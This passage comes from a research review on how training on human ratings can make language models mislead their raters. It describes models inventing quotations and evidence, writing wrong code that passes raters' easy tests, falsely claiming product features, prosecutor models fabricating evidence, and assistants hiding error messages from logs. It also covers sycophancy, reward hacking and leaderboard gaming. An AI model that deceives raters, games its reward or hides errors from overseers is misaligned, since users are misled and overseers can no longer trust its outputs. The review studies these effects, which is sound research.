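As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the models on correctness, rewarding an answer only if it matched the gold label and a program only if it passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions per task. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than with the other rewards. The training method could therefore improve the models when the reward tracked correctness. On the question-answering task, however, the control also differed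 in that it rewarded only the choice of answer, so the models got no reward for arguing more persuasively, whether the answer was right or wrong. Evaluators often found these arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure.

### How wrong outputs came to persuade

Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals. The starting model defended a wrong answer with general remarks about publishers' costs. The trained model defended the same answer with made-up quotations full of figures about the British and Australian economies, and the evaluator accepted it because of the statistics. In other cases, the trained model quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked them up could be misled.

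The trained model also contradicted itself less. The starting model sometimes argued for one option and then chose the other, which gave evaluators an easy reason to reject the answer. After training, errors of reasoning were harder to spot, but the answers were no more accurate. Consistency is normally a strength in an argument, so it is reasonable for raters to reward it.

Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the starting model typically failed the first. In one example, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests but failed the evaluator's first test. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set but passed every test the evaluator tried. This is roughly what one would expect, because training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests and evaluators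 also wrote easy tests.

The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. Evaluators tended to look first for lines that would obviously crash on unusual inputs, such as a reference to an item before the start of a list, and these programs contained fewer of them. Evaluators who could not follow the code relied on their own tests, which these programs were likely to pass. In the question-answering task, evaluators approved more wrong answers with full confidence, while in programming most of the added approvals were made with 75% confidence.

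Wen and colleagues also tested whether an automatic detector could find what the evaluators missed. Other researchers had built a classifier that uses a model's internal activity to identify flawed programs. On a deliberately sabotaged model, it scored 99.3% on a measure where chance is 50%, but an improved version did little better than chance on the model trained by RLHF. One possible reason is that the sabotaged model produced flaws in response to a signal, which may leave a clear internal trace, while a small model that writes a wrong program may have no internal sign that the program is wrong.

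### Faults in the question-answering experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reran the published code because they wanted to build on the study. They reproduced the pattern in the general-reward setting, where the reward rose and correctness fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of cases. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered "B" in 88.5% of cases. If A and B are correct equally often, a model that almost always gives the same letter will be right about half the time, whatever the passage says.

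Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the information available during training. The code cut every passage to its first 482 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), although passages average about 5,000 tokens and Llama 2 can take in 4,096. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It found that about 86 to 88% of the time they did not, so for most questions the model being trained could only guess.

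The reward model had even less information. It received the question, the two options, and the model's answer and argument, but none of the passage, so it could not tell an invented quotation from a real one. In the debate study that supplied the task-specific judgments, people also judged without the whole passage, but they had help, such as a tool that marked whether a quotation appeared in the text.

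An appendix table in the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, so Chandna and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they object that the paper never mentions these limits. However, the paper does not mention the cut to 482 tokens, and it calls the procedure a standard RLHF pipeline.

To test whether these faults mattered, Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward with several changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also told the model to reason before choosing an answer, and instructed the reward model to discount quotations that did not match the passage. As the reward rose, correctness now rose too, from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, correctness had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

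The researchers had changed several things at once, so they also ran a version with the new model and instructions but without the full passages. Correctness stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the passage. But correctness did not fall as the reward rose, even though the main faults had returned. The decline in the original therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions. This is in tension with the reanalysis's claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

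Chandna and colleagues counted reward hacking as present only when the reward rose and correctness fell. In the original study, correctness fell by less than two points, and the important finding was that people approved more wrong answers. A model whose correctness stays near 50% while its arguments improve would not meet their definition, but it could still mislead evaluators more often.

The reanalysis did not repeat the human study, so nobody measured whether people found the model's wrong answers more convincing than before. Even in the corrected version, 28% of answers were still wrong. A 23-point rise in correctness would make the model much more useful overall, but people could still mistake a larger share of the remaining wrong answers for correct ones.

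Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model with the task-specific reward, though they saw no reason why it would avoid the same problems. They examined the programming task only lightly. The code limited both problem descriptions and programs to 384 tokens, which cut off about 30 to 35% of the descriptions. They suggest that the limit on programs may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code, but they did not test this by training a model without the limits.

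### The reply, and how much of each result survives

A version of the reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 includes a reply from the original researchers, who say the missing passage was a deliberate part of the design. They argue that raters with little time cannot check a long article for every answer, so a reward model without the article is a fair stand-in for them. They also say that earlier experiments on supervision used similar restrictions, that popular training software commonly shortens inputs, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts even if the largest developers can.

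The two sides also disagree about what counts as unintended. The original paper contrasts its result with studies in which researchers induce deception on purpose. Chandna and colleagues think the experiment comes close to such a study, because the model cannot find the answer and the reward cannot check it. Wen and colleagues reply that they never instructed the model to deceive or rewarded deception as such, though they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

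Their defence that shortened inputs are common is more convincing for the reward model than for the model in training. Many people do rate answers without reading the sources. But the experiment was supposed to study only the rater's limits, and a rater who lacks time to read a passage is quite different from a model that never received it. The defence does little to justify withholding the passage from the model, since a developer would normally avoid training a model on questions it can't answer.

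Suppose raters approve 75% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones. A model that can find the right answer raises its chance of approval by 20 percentage points whenever it replaces a wrong answer with a right one. If a model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, switching gains it nothing on average, and it can raise its approval only by arguing better for whichever answer it chose. Formal models of training give more exact conditions for when accuracy or persuasion raises approval more, but in most of the original question-answering runs, the model could do little to become more accurate.

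The human results for question answering still hold, but they apply to a narrower situation. When a model usually lacks the information to answer and the reward cannot check the answer, training can make the model's wrong answers considerably more persuasive, even to people who have the passage and three minutes to consult it. Something similar could happen wherever developers train on questions beyond a model's ability. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. The corrected run also suggests that the effect on correctness can reverse when the model and reward have the information they need.

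The programming result is stronger. The model received most descriptions in full, and the two easy tests gave it real information about whether a program worked. The length limits are also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the control run, which trained on true correctness, probably had the same limits and still improved the programs. Chandna and colleagues wrote in the LessWrong version that they would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect.

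The researchers designed the reward for the programs by hand, and a reward model fitted to real verdicts might have penalised code that evaluators found hard to follow. The experiment had only ten evaluators, and a stronger model might have written correct programs as easily as ones that pass only simple tests. The result shows that training on a quick check can produce errors that people making similar quick checks will miss, but it does not give a reliable estimate of how large the effect would be in a current commercial model.

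Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback clearly creates an incentive to mislead, and that production systems trained on user reactions have already misled users, as sycophancy in released chatbots illustrates. They question how much this incentive affects models' actual behaviour in ordinary RLHF with paid raters.

### When the model has the facts and the rater does not

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of a model that lacks the answer. The shopping assistants trained in this experiment always had a complete table of the products' features, which the customer could not see. A customer who wanted a television with 8K resolution, for example, would have to rely on the assistant to learn whether any of three models had it. The assistant could always be honest, because it could say when the table left a feature unspecified. The raters lacked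 a tool, namely access to the table.

Another AI model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, played the customers and the raters during training. It compared pairs of conversations as soon as they ended, before the customer found out whether the purchase was suitable. The researchers scored each customer's result as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

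As training went on, satisfaction rose steadily while the customers' actual score fell below zero. One trained assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did. The gap grew even though the model had the right answer all along, so the effect does not require missing information. But the raters in this training were simulated, and they may be easier or harder to mislead than people.

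Liang and colleagues then tested two assistants with 200 people. One had learned from immediate ratings, and the other from ratings that the simulated customers gave after seeing a simulated outcome of their decision. Participants rated the conversation, and those who bought a product then learned whether it met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
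|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only the immediate ratings could not have told the assistant that helped people from the one that left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. But the human test did not include the assistant as it was before training, so the evidence that training on immediate ratings made it worse comes only from the simulations. Real customers can also often look up a product's features, which would make false claims less effective.

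*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language that misleads without necessarily being false. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction score, far more than before training. In a shopping task, the model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague wording and true statements that give a false impression. These counts don't measure how many people the language would mislead, but the change was in the same direction as in the other shopping experiment.

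### Rewarding persuasion itself

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) went further by rewarding a model for changing a judge's belief. The study used 1,221 criminal trials from London's Old Bailey court between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence. A language model with 4 or 8 billion parameters played the prosecutor and had three turns to argue for conviction. A larger model played the judge, without access to the list, and stated the probability of guilt after each turn. The reward was the judge's final probability minus the starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

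The judge's belief started at either 50% or, in a "stubborn" version, 10%. Before training, the two prosecutors raised the stubborn judge's belief by an average of 49 and 37 points. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, although the prosecutors were instructed to be honest. Prosecutors also distorted real evidence more often and told the judge directly what to believe. Training also increased fabrication in two other settings, about selling houses and nutrition.

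Unlike an ordinary rating, a persuasion reward fixes the conclusion in advance. A developer normally asks a rater whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is better, and the model can give any answer. As long as raters approve right answers more often than wrong ones, a model that can find the right answer benefits from giving it. The prosecutor, however, was rewarded more the surer the judge was of guilt, even if the defendant was innocent, and could never gain by admitting that the case was weak. A judge who weighed the evidence perfectly would not have changed that, though such a judge might have made fabrication useless.

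The original question-answering experiment came closer to rewarding persuasion than its design suggests. In the reproduction, the trained model nearly always chose the same letter, so training could mainly improve its argument for a fixed answer. The programming task differed because a program that really worked always earned the full reward.

Both dishonest and legitimate methods worked on the judge. Wei and colleagues compared 8,800 trials to see which of 42 persuasion strategies were associated with a higher final belief, adjusting for differences between cases, models and instructions. The strategies most strongly linked to success included distorting evidence, inventing it and dictating the judge's belief, as well as some that the researchers class as legitimate, such as logical argument. The reward did not depend on which kind of method was used, and training favoured whichever successful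 methods the model found most easily.

The simulated judge was instructed that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, which probably made fabrication easier than it would be with people. In one case, a trained prosecutor cited surveillance video from a pub decades before such video existed, an error a human juror would probably notice. The figures therefore show what this reward encourages when the judge is trusting, and cannot be used to predict how many false claims would get past a person.

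An AI model also counted the fabrications. People reviewed its verdicts on 30 trials and agreed with 95% of them. But those trials came from untrained models and from models that the researchers had penalised for dishonest strategies, not from the models that fabricated most. The exact count is therefore less certain than the finding that fabrications increased greatly.

Some of the fabrication may not have been deliberate. The researchers showed the models false claims from the models' own arguments and asked whether each was an accurate fact about the case. As training continued, the models became worse at recognising a given set of false claims, and they did worse still when asked mid-trial, in the role of prosecutor. Further training made them almost perfect at this test but hardly reduced their use of dishonest strategies. The dishonesty therefore did not persist mainly because the models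 could not recognise false claims.

Penalties worked better. When Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each kind of dishonest or coercive strategy in a trial, the number of such strategies fell by more than half, and coercion fell more than distortion of the facts. The effect on a judge's belief grew by only about a quarter during training, much less than without the penalty. The penalty relied on an automatic auditor that could compare every claim with the full list of evidence, which the judge never had.

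## Formal models of how training uses rater error

In several training experiments, people accepted more wrong answers after a model had learned from ratings, though not with every reward. Mathematical models describe when this should happen and how large the effect can be. The effect depends largely on whether raters' errors are random or biased in one direction.

### Random and shared errors

Suppose many raters compare the same right and wrong answer, and each independently has a 55% chance of picking the right one. After 101 comparisons, there is still about a 16% chance that the majority favours the wrong answer. After 1,001 comparisons, the chance is below 0.1%. If each rater has only a 45% chance of being right, more comparisons make it nearly certain that the majority favours the wrong answer.

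*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this second pattern among people labelling data for an AI system. When the event they were looking for was at its rarest or most common, the average person was wrong more often than right, and pooling more judgments raised the error rate.

Random errors don't disappear completely with more data because, as *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, the share of wrong labels stays the same. If raters would choose the right answer in 80% of pairs but a random fifth of the labels are flipped, the right answer wins in only 68%. The reward model then scores it 0.75 points higher than the wrong answer, instead of 1.39. The right answer still scores higher, and a developer can make up for the smaller gap with more optimisation pressure. Random flips reverse the order only if they affect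 more than half of the labels.

Reward models can therefore tolerate a lot of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones and measured how often the resulting reward model ranked the better answer higher on a standard benchmark. Accuracy was 84% with the original labels, 80% with a quarter of them random and 76% with half random. It fell close to chance only when every label was random.

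Patterned errors can do more damage than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label flips with flips that favored shorter answers. Once the patterned flips reached 20%, a training method designed to withstand noisy labels did worse than the ordinary method it was meant to improve on.

A small error shared by only some raters can still affect the reward. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters whose judgment shifts under stress. If 20% of judgments come from stressed raters, and stress makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer, the overall preference shifts by 3 percentage points, however many raters there are. A shift from 50% to 53% raises the reward for that kind of answer by 0.12 relative to the alternative. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured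 this effect in real preference data.

Comparing several reward models may not reveal an error they all learned from raters. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) proves a related result for classifiers that sort items into two classes. Label errors shift every classifier the same way unless they are equally likely in both directions. The classifiers' agreement cannot reveal this shared shift. Raters make such unequal errors when they approve wrong answers more often than they reject right ones.

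Real rating errors probably fall between the two extremes. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that raters disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) links inconsistent ratings to a prompt's framing and content. The same raters' errors may average out on one kind of question but consistently favor wrong answers on another.

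### How pressure changes the share of wrong answers

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace a shared error from the ratings to the trained model's behaviour. They start from the usual RLHF objective, where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. If training finds the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer is

new probability = starting probability × e^(βr) / Z

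Here *r* is the answer's reward and β = 1/λ is the optimisation pressure. Dividing by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's reward.

In one example, a model gives a right answer 80% of the time and a convincing wrong one 20% of the time. If raters prefer the wrong answer in 60% of pairs, Bradley–Terry scores it ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, points higher than the right one. Each unit of pressure then multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. At a pressure of 1, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375, and the wrong answer's share rises from 20% to 27%. The table gives this share for other preferences and pressures.

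| Raters prefer the wrong answer in | No training | Pressure 1 | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of pairs | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 53% of pairs | 20% | 22% | 31% | 45% |
| 50% of pairs | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 45% of pairs | 20% | 17% | 8% | 3% |

Training makes the wrong answer more common if raters prefer it in more than half of the pairs and less common if they prefer it in fewer than half, and stronger training makes the change larger. Even when raters choose the wrong answer 45% of the time, strong training on their ratings nearly eliminates it. If they choose it 53% of the time, the same amount of training more than doubles its share. A small difference between two groups of raters can therefore lead to very different models.

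### Conditions for a flaw to spread

A real model can give many different answers, so Shapira and colleagues derive a more general condition. Let *g* be 1 for an answer with some flaw and 0 for any other answer. Their main example of a flaw is sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. The change in the share of flawed answers is

change = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when flawed answers have a higher average weight e^(βr) than the others. If *p* is the starting share of flawed answers, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of answers with and without the flaw, the formula becomes

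change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the two-answer example at a pressure of 1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.1. The change is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.1, or about 7 percentage points, which matches the rise from 20% to 27%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero if the model almost never shows the flaw, so a model that reliably gives the right answer, whatever the user believes, is much less likely to become sycophantic.

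When pressure is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the flaw spreads if flawed answers have a higher average reward than the others. The change in p is roughly βp(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages.

That difference depends on how raters judge pairs of one flawed and one sound answer. For each pair, Shapira and colleagues convert the probability *q* that raters prefer the flawed answer to log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), then average over all pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' preferences exactly, this bias statistic equals the difference in average reward. A positive value means weak training will make the flaw more common.

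The statistic can be negative even if raters usually prefer the flawed answer. Suppose nine in ten sycophantic answers are polite and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Sycophantic answers then win 54% of all pairs. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the absurd answers lose by such a wide margin. Weak training on these preferences would make sycophancy slightly less common.

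Real preferences rarely fit Bradley–Terry exactly, so the statistic has to be clearly above zero to guarantee that the average reward favours the flaw. If the fitted probabilities are off by 2 percentage points on average and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, the statistic must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. A 56% preference for the flawed answer in every such pair would put it just above that threshold.

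Raters might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they don't know enough to see that the user is mistaken. If the cause is lack of knowledge, Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

The paper also calculates the smallest change to the reward that would stop sycophancy from increasing: a fixed deduction for answers that agree with a false belief. In the two-answer example with a 60% preference for the wrong answer, a deduction of 0.41 points would keep that answer's share at 20%, however strongly training optimizes for the reward. The deduction would not correct the wrong answers the model already gives, and to apply it, a developer would need a reliable way to detect answers that agree with a false belief.

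### How often rewards favour a false belief

To see how common such a tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 answers supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the answers.

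On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer with "Are you sure?" than when the user only suggested an answer.

The researchers then tested whether this tilt predicted how sycophancy would change under optimisation. They had a different model answer each prompt N times without special instructions and kept the answer with the highest reward, a method known as best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

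Part of this result is almost automatic, because the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers. But the tilt was measured on answers that another model wrote on instruction, so the test does show that it carries over to answers a model gives without such instructions. The average reward also predicted the right direction under selection for the very highest scores, which was not guaranteed.

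The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before it. Both versions were existing public models, so the comparison doesn't establish that the measured tilt caused the increase.

The 30–40% figure is uncertain. The instructions may have affected style as well as content, and a reward model might score an answer written to support the user higher because of its more assured tone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also suit the purpose poorly, such as one where the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

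The test also uses already trained reward models, so the tilt may come from those models rather than from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that a set of superficial features had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer answers matching a user's views, but they did not calculate their bias statistic from human ratings.

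### Raters who see only part of what happened

The theory so far takes raters' preferences as given. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, derive them from what raters can see. In their model, raters know what they want and reason sensibly, but they see only part of the record of what an AI system did, such as a log file, and guess the rest.

The true value of an outcome depends on everything that happened, while its apparent value is what the rater expects it to be worth after seeing only the visible part. With unlimited comparisons, ordinary RLHF learns the apparent value and trains the model to raise it. For any model, averaged over its work,

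apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

where the terms on the right are the average amounts by which the rater overrates some outcomes and underrates others.

If the model that looks best is not the true best, it has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the true best, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. It must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first case deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, and neither requires intent on the model's part. Their main theorem states that at least one of them must occur.

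They illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a failed installation is worth −3 to the user if the error is visible and −4 if it is hidden, while an untouched computer is worth 0. A rater who sees an empty log may think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the assistant never tried. The empty log then has an expected value of −0.4 to the rater, who therefore prefers the hidden error to the visible one, although it is worse for the user. The rater would prefer the visible error only if they thought the chance of a hidden failure was above 75%.

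Overjustification happens when raters are too suspicious. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 with a short log and 8 with a long one that the user doesn't want to read, and a skipped installation is worth 4. The short log doesn't confirm a successful installation, so a rater who thinks it equally likely that the assistant skipped the work rates it 7. The long log proves that the work was done, so the rater gives it the full 8. Training therefore favours the long log, and the user loses 2 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

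A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for some of this. In simulations of the two installation tasks, correcting for the rater's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs can be insufficient, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages. The developer therefore cannot learn from ratings how much the user values each of those outcomes separately.

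*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) attributes part of the problem to a mismatch in information. The rater sees only the log, but the reward model is trained on the full record, so the model can learn that the command for hiding errors leads to good ratings. A reward model trained only on the log could not learn this. In theory, it might score full records more accurately than the rater could, because it would treat an error message as bad wherever it appeared.

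The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same visible record and that raters' choices follow a Bradley–Terry-style formula. Liang and colleagues point out that it also leaves out anything that happens to the user later, such as an unsuitable purchase.

### A bound on the loss from mistaken beliefs

Raters can also be wrong about what the AI system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who thinks the car will drive perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives clumsily, it may go off the edge.

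The researchers compare the rater's beliefs with the beliefs that would produce the best trained system. Suppose the rater misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ. Then

loss in total value ≤ δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later step counts compared with the one before. If δ is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the loss is at most 5. If γ is 0.99, it can be up to 50, because the system may run into the same mistake many times over a long task.

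Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to several mistakes by using the largest one, but this works only if the rater misjudges no more than one action in each situation. Suppose a good action is worth 1 and a bad one 0, and the rater values them at 0.4 and 0.5. The largest mistake is 0.6, but the rater prefers the bad action, which loses 1 in a single step. If the rater can misjudge both actions, the safe bound is twice as large, 2δ / (1 − γ).

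Either version gives only an upper bound. A large mistake does no harm if the rater still prefers the better action, and the bound doesn't predict which way behaviour will change. It also assumes that raters never choose at random, that training follows every preference, and that the system learns each situation separately. The last assumption fails for language models, since changing a model's response to one prompt affects its responses to others.

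In a small simulated world with cliffs, the trained agent usually did best when the simulated rater had an accurate belief about how clumsy it was. The researchers also showed people a video of a car driving either safely or badly before they rated other driving clips. Those who had seen the bad driving chose cautious clips more often (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video.

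### Extreme rewards and imperfect training

Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model with unlimited capacity, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Even with these assumptions, the average reward predicts the direction of change only under weak pressure. Under strong pressure, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average.

Suppose every right answer has a reward of 1. Nine in ten wrong answers have a reward of 0, and the rest are unusually convincing and have a reward of 2. The average reward of wrong answers is then 0.2, and raters prefer the right answer in 68% of pairs. If 20% of the model's answers are wrong at the start, training at a pressure of 1 reduces that share to 13%. Above a pressure of about 2.2, training increases the share of wrong answers instead. At a pressure of 5 it reaches 79%, and nearly all of those wrong answers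 are the convincing kind. A developer who tested only light training would conclude that these ratings were safe to use.

The reversal can also favor corrections, when a few with very high rewards beat sycophantic answers that have a higher average reward. The one-half rule in the two-answer example holds at every level of optimization pressure only because all the wrong answers in that example are alike.

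In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) found signs of the harmful reversal in real reward models. They scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a mathematics or programming problem with a language model. Right answers had higher rewards on average, but the rewards of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, best-of-N selection first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N grew.

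If rewards follow bell curves, the best wrong answer typically catches up with the best right one at about

N = exp( (difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²) )

When the averages differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, this happens at about 90 attempts. The extreme rewards may come from quirks of the reward models rather than from the people whose ratings trained them, so the result doesn't show that people find a few wrong answers exceptionally convincing.

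The penalty for straying from the starting model may not prevent this either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough, a model can earn an enormous average reward while hardly changing and without improving. For example, raising the frequency of an output from one in a million to two in a million barely changes the model, but if that output's reward is a billion, the average reward rises by a thousand.

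Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, and neither appeared to have such extreme rewards. They prove that when large errors are rarer than that, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it. They doubt that the errors are independent in practice. If raters are impressed by a certain kind of wrong answer, their errors depend on whether the answer is right.

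Real training also stops well short of the exact optimum, which changes which errors matter. In a simplified model analysed by Shang and colleagues, each answer's score inside the language model, which determines its probability, changes at a rate of

current probability × (its reward − the average reward)

This is why rater errors on very rare answers barely affect training, although in the exact solution a high enough reward would make even a very rare answer dominate. In practice, a moderately convincing mistake that the model already makes often may spread sooner than a rare one that would fool nearly everyone.

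## Ratings and expert tests of deployed models

The experiments and proofs so far concern small or simplified systems. Developers of commercial models combine many kinds of feedback, test the result before release and fix it when users complain, so errors that spread in an experiment might not survive in a product. Public rankings, developers' own reports and expert tests give some evidence of whether such errors persist. However, outsiders see only the finished model, and its developer has usually changed several things at once.

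### How Arena turns votes into scores

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn its visitors' votes into scores, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains for one of the rankings. Each model gets one score, whereas RLHF uses the formula to score each answer. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one. The scores use the Elo scale.

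Arena (2026) publishes each model's score with a margin of error and a range of ranks the model might hold. The margin reflects only random variation in which votes came in, not mistakes that voters share.

Arena's voters are non-expert raters, some because they don't know the subject and others because they could check an answer but don't spend the time. They also vote on answers to their own questions, which is where Shapira and colleagues expect ignorance to bias ratings most.

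### General and expert rankings

In November 2025, LMArena (now Arena) introduced a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025. Two leading models, one from Anthropic and one from xAI, changed places between the two.

| | General ranking | Expert ranking | Difference |
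|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 | +85 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 | −25 |

Grok's five-point lead in the general ranking gives it an expected score of 51%, which is close to a tie. Opus led by 105 points on expert prompts, which gives it an expected score of 65%.

The prompts changed along with the voters, so the difference in the table may not reflect a rater–expert gap. Suppose every voter picks the right answer when only one of the two is right, and otherwise picks at random. A model's expected score is then 50% plus half its lead in the percentage of questions answered correctly. If both models answer 95% of everyday questions correctly, each is expected to score 50%. If one answers 80% of hard questions correctly and the other 50%, the better one is expected to score 65%. Equally skilled voters could therefore produce the whole difference in the table.

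Some of LMArena's other figures fit this explanation. Models that reason at length before answering typically scored 15 points higher in the expert ranking than in the general one, while other models scored 9 points lower. Extra reasoning should help most on hard problems, no matter who votes. But Opus 4.5 without extended reasoning gained the most, 85 points, while the version with extended reasoning gained about 52.

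LMArena also applied style control, a statistical adjustment meant to remove the effect of features such as length and formatting. If general voters care more about these features than experts do, the adjustment removed part of that difference before the comparison. The remaining difference could reflect the difficulty of the questions, the voters' knowledge, or aspects of style that the adjustment missed. Arena has developed a similar control for emotional tone, after noticing that newer models wrote more expressively than older ones.

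Neither the comparison nor Arena's guide explains how a user qualifies as an expert. To measure the voters' contribution, Arena would have to show both groups the same pairs of answers.

More recent scores cover newer models but don't compare non-expert ratings with expert verdicts. In September 2026, Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* listed 1797 points for OpenAI's model and 1762 for Anthropic's in Arena's web development ranking, which gives GPT-6 Astra an expected score of 55% against Claude Fable 5.1. Voters there can try the web pages that models build, so they can notice a broken button more easily than a security flaw.

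### Tuning models to public votes

A high rank on Arena is good publicity, which gives developers a reason to aim for votes. By April 2025, LMArena had collected more than 3 million votes on over 400 models and had run more than 300 pre-release tests.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined how developers could use such tests to enter several versions privately, see their scores and publish only the best. The researchers tried this on Arena and found that it raised the published score even when the versions were identical. Entering different versions raised it further.

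Suppose chance shifts each measured score by about 5 points (one standard deviation). If ten versions are identical, the top scorer will score about 8 points too high on average, although voters like it no more than the others. If the versions also differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points, voters will actually prefer the top scorer to the average version by about 30 points.

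In the second case, the developer is applying best-of-N selection to whole models. Votes decide the choice directly, without a reward model, so the selection can't exploit a reward model's quirks, but it can exploit any error that voters share. It can also pick the most accurate version if voters notice accuracy.

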